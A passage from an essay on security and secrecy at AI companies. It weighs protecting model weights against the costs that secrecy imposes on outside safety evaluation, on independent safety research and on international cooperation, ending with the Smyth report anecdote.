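Others conclude from the same risk that AI companies need much stronger security. RAND warned in 2024 that if AI advanced quickly, companies would have to invest far more in security than they appeared to be planning, starting at once. A first version of an *SL5 Standard for AI Security* followed in 2026. The case for stronger security is good, because weights are easier to guard than ideas and a thief can run a stolen model without the owner's restrictions. In the worked example, a leader that protects its weights keeps its six-month lead, which it could spend on safety.

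Ord's advice is compatible with this. He doubts that developers can rely on secrecy, but a developer can both start safety work early and guard its weights. If its security fails, it will have lost less than a developer that put off the safety work.

### What secrecy costs

The highest levels of protection for methods would change how researchers work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe isolated buildings, background checks like those for government secrets, and limits on travel and communication. Their main principle is compartmentalisation, which means telling each person about only part of a project. This limits what a spy can learn, but it may also prevent an employee from recognising that the project as a whole is dangerous.

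Outside evaluation raises the same problem. METR's six people at Anthropic can judge the company's safety only if they see much of its work, and any of them could leak it. Protecting weights interferes much less with evaluation, because evaluators can test a model thoroughly without being able to copy it.

Defences against distillation may also mislead safety researchers. The American agencies advised developers to subtly alter a model's answers when they suspect that a customer is distilling it. An independent researcher who sends a model thousands of questions to test its safety could easily look like such a customer. The researcher would then unknowingly publish results based on answers that ordinary users never see.

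Secrecy also makes agreements harder. Zaidi and Dafoe, as Hatz summarises them, argue that it can damage an organisation's own deliberations and the trust that cooperation requires. Hatz also reviews political scientist Jeffrey Ding's study of American cooperation with Russia and China on nuclear safety. Ding found that sharing the more complex safety technologies took a great deal of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. An American AI company that wanted to help a Chinese one control its models would face the same risk if the American company's safety methods also revealed how it builds its own models.

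A sensible compromise is to guard weights and a few especially dangerous methods closely and publish most safety findings. Groves tried something similar with the Smyth report, which he commissioned partly to draw a clear line between what scientists could and couldn't discuss. But its first edition contained a sentence about reactor poisoning, in which a by-product of fission absorbs neutrons and can shut a reactor down. The government removed the sentence from the next edition. Soviet readers compared the two editions line by line and realised that the missing sentence was important.
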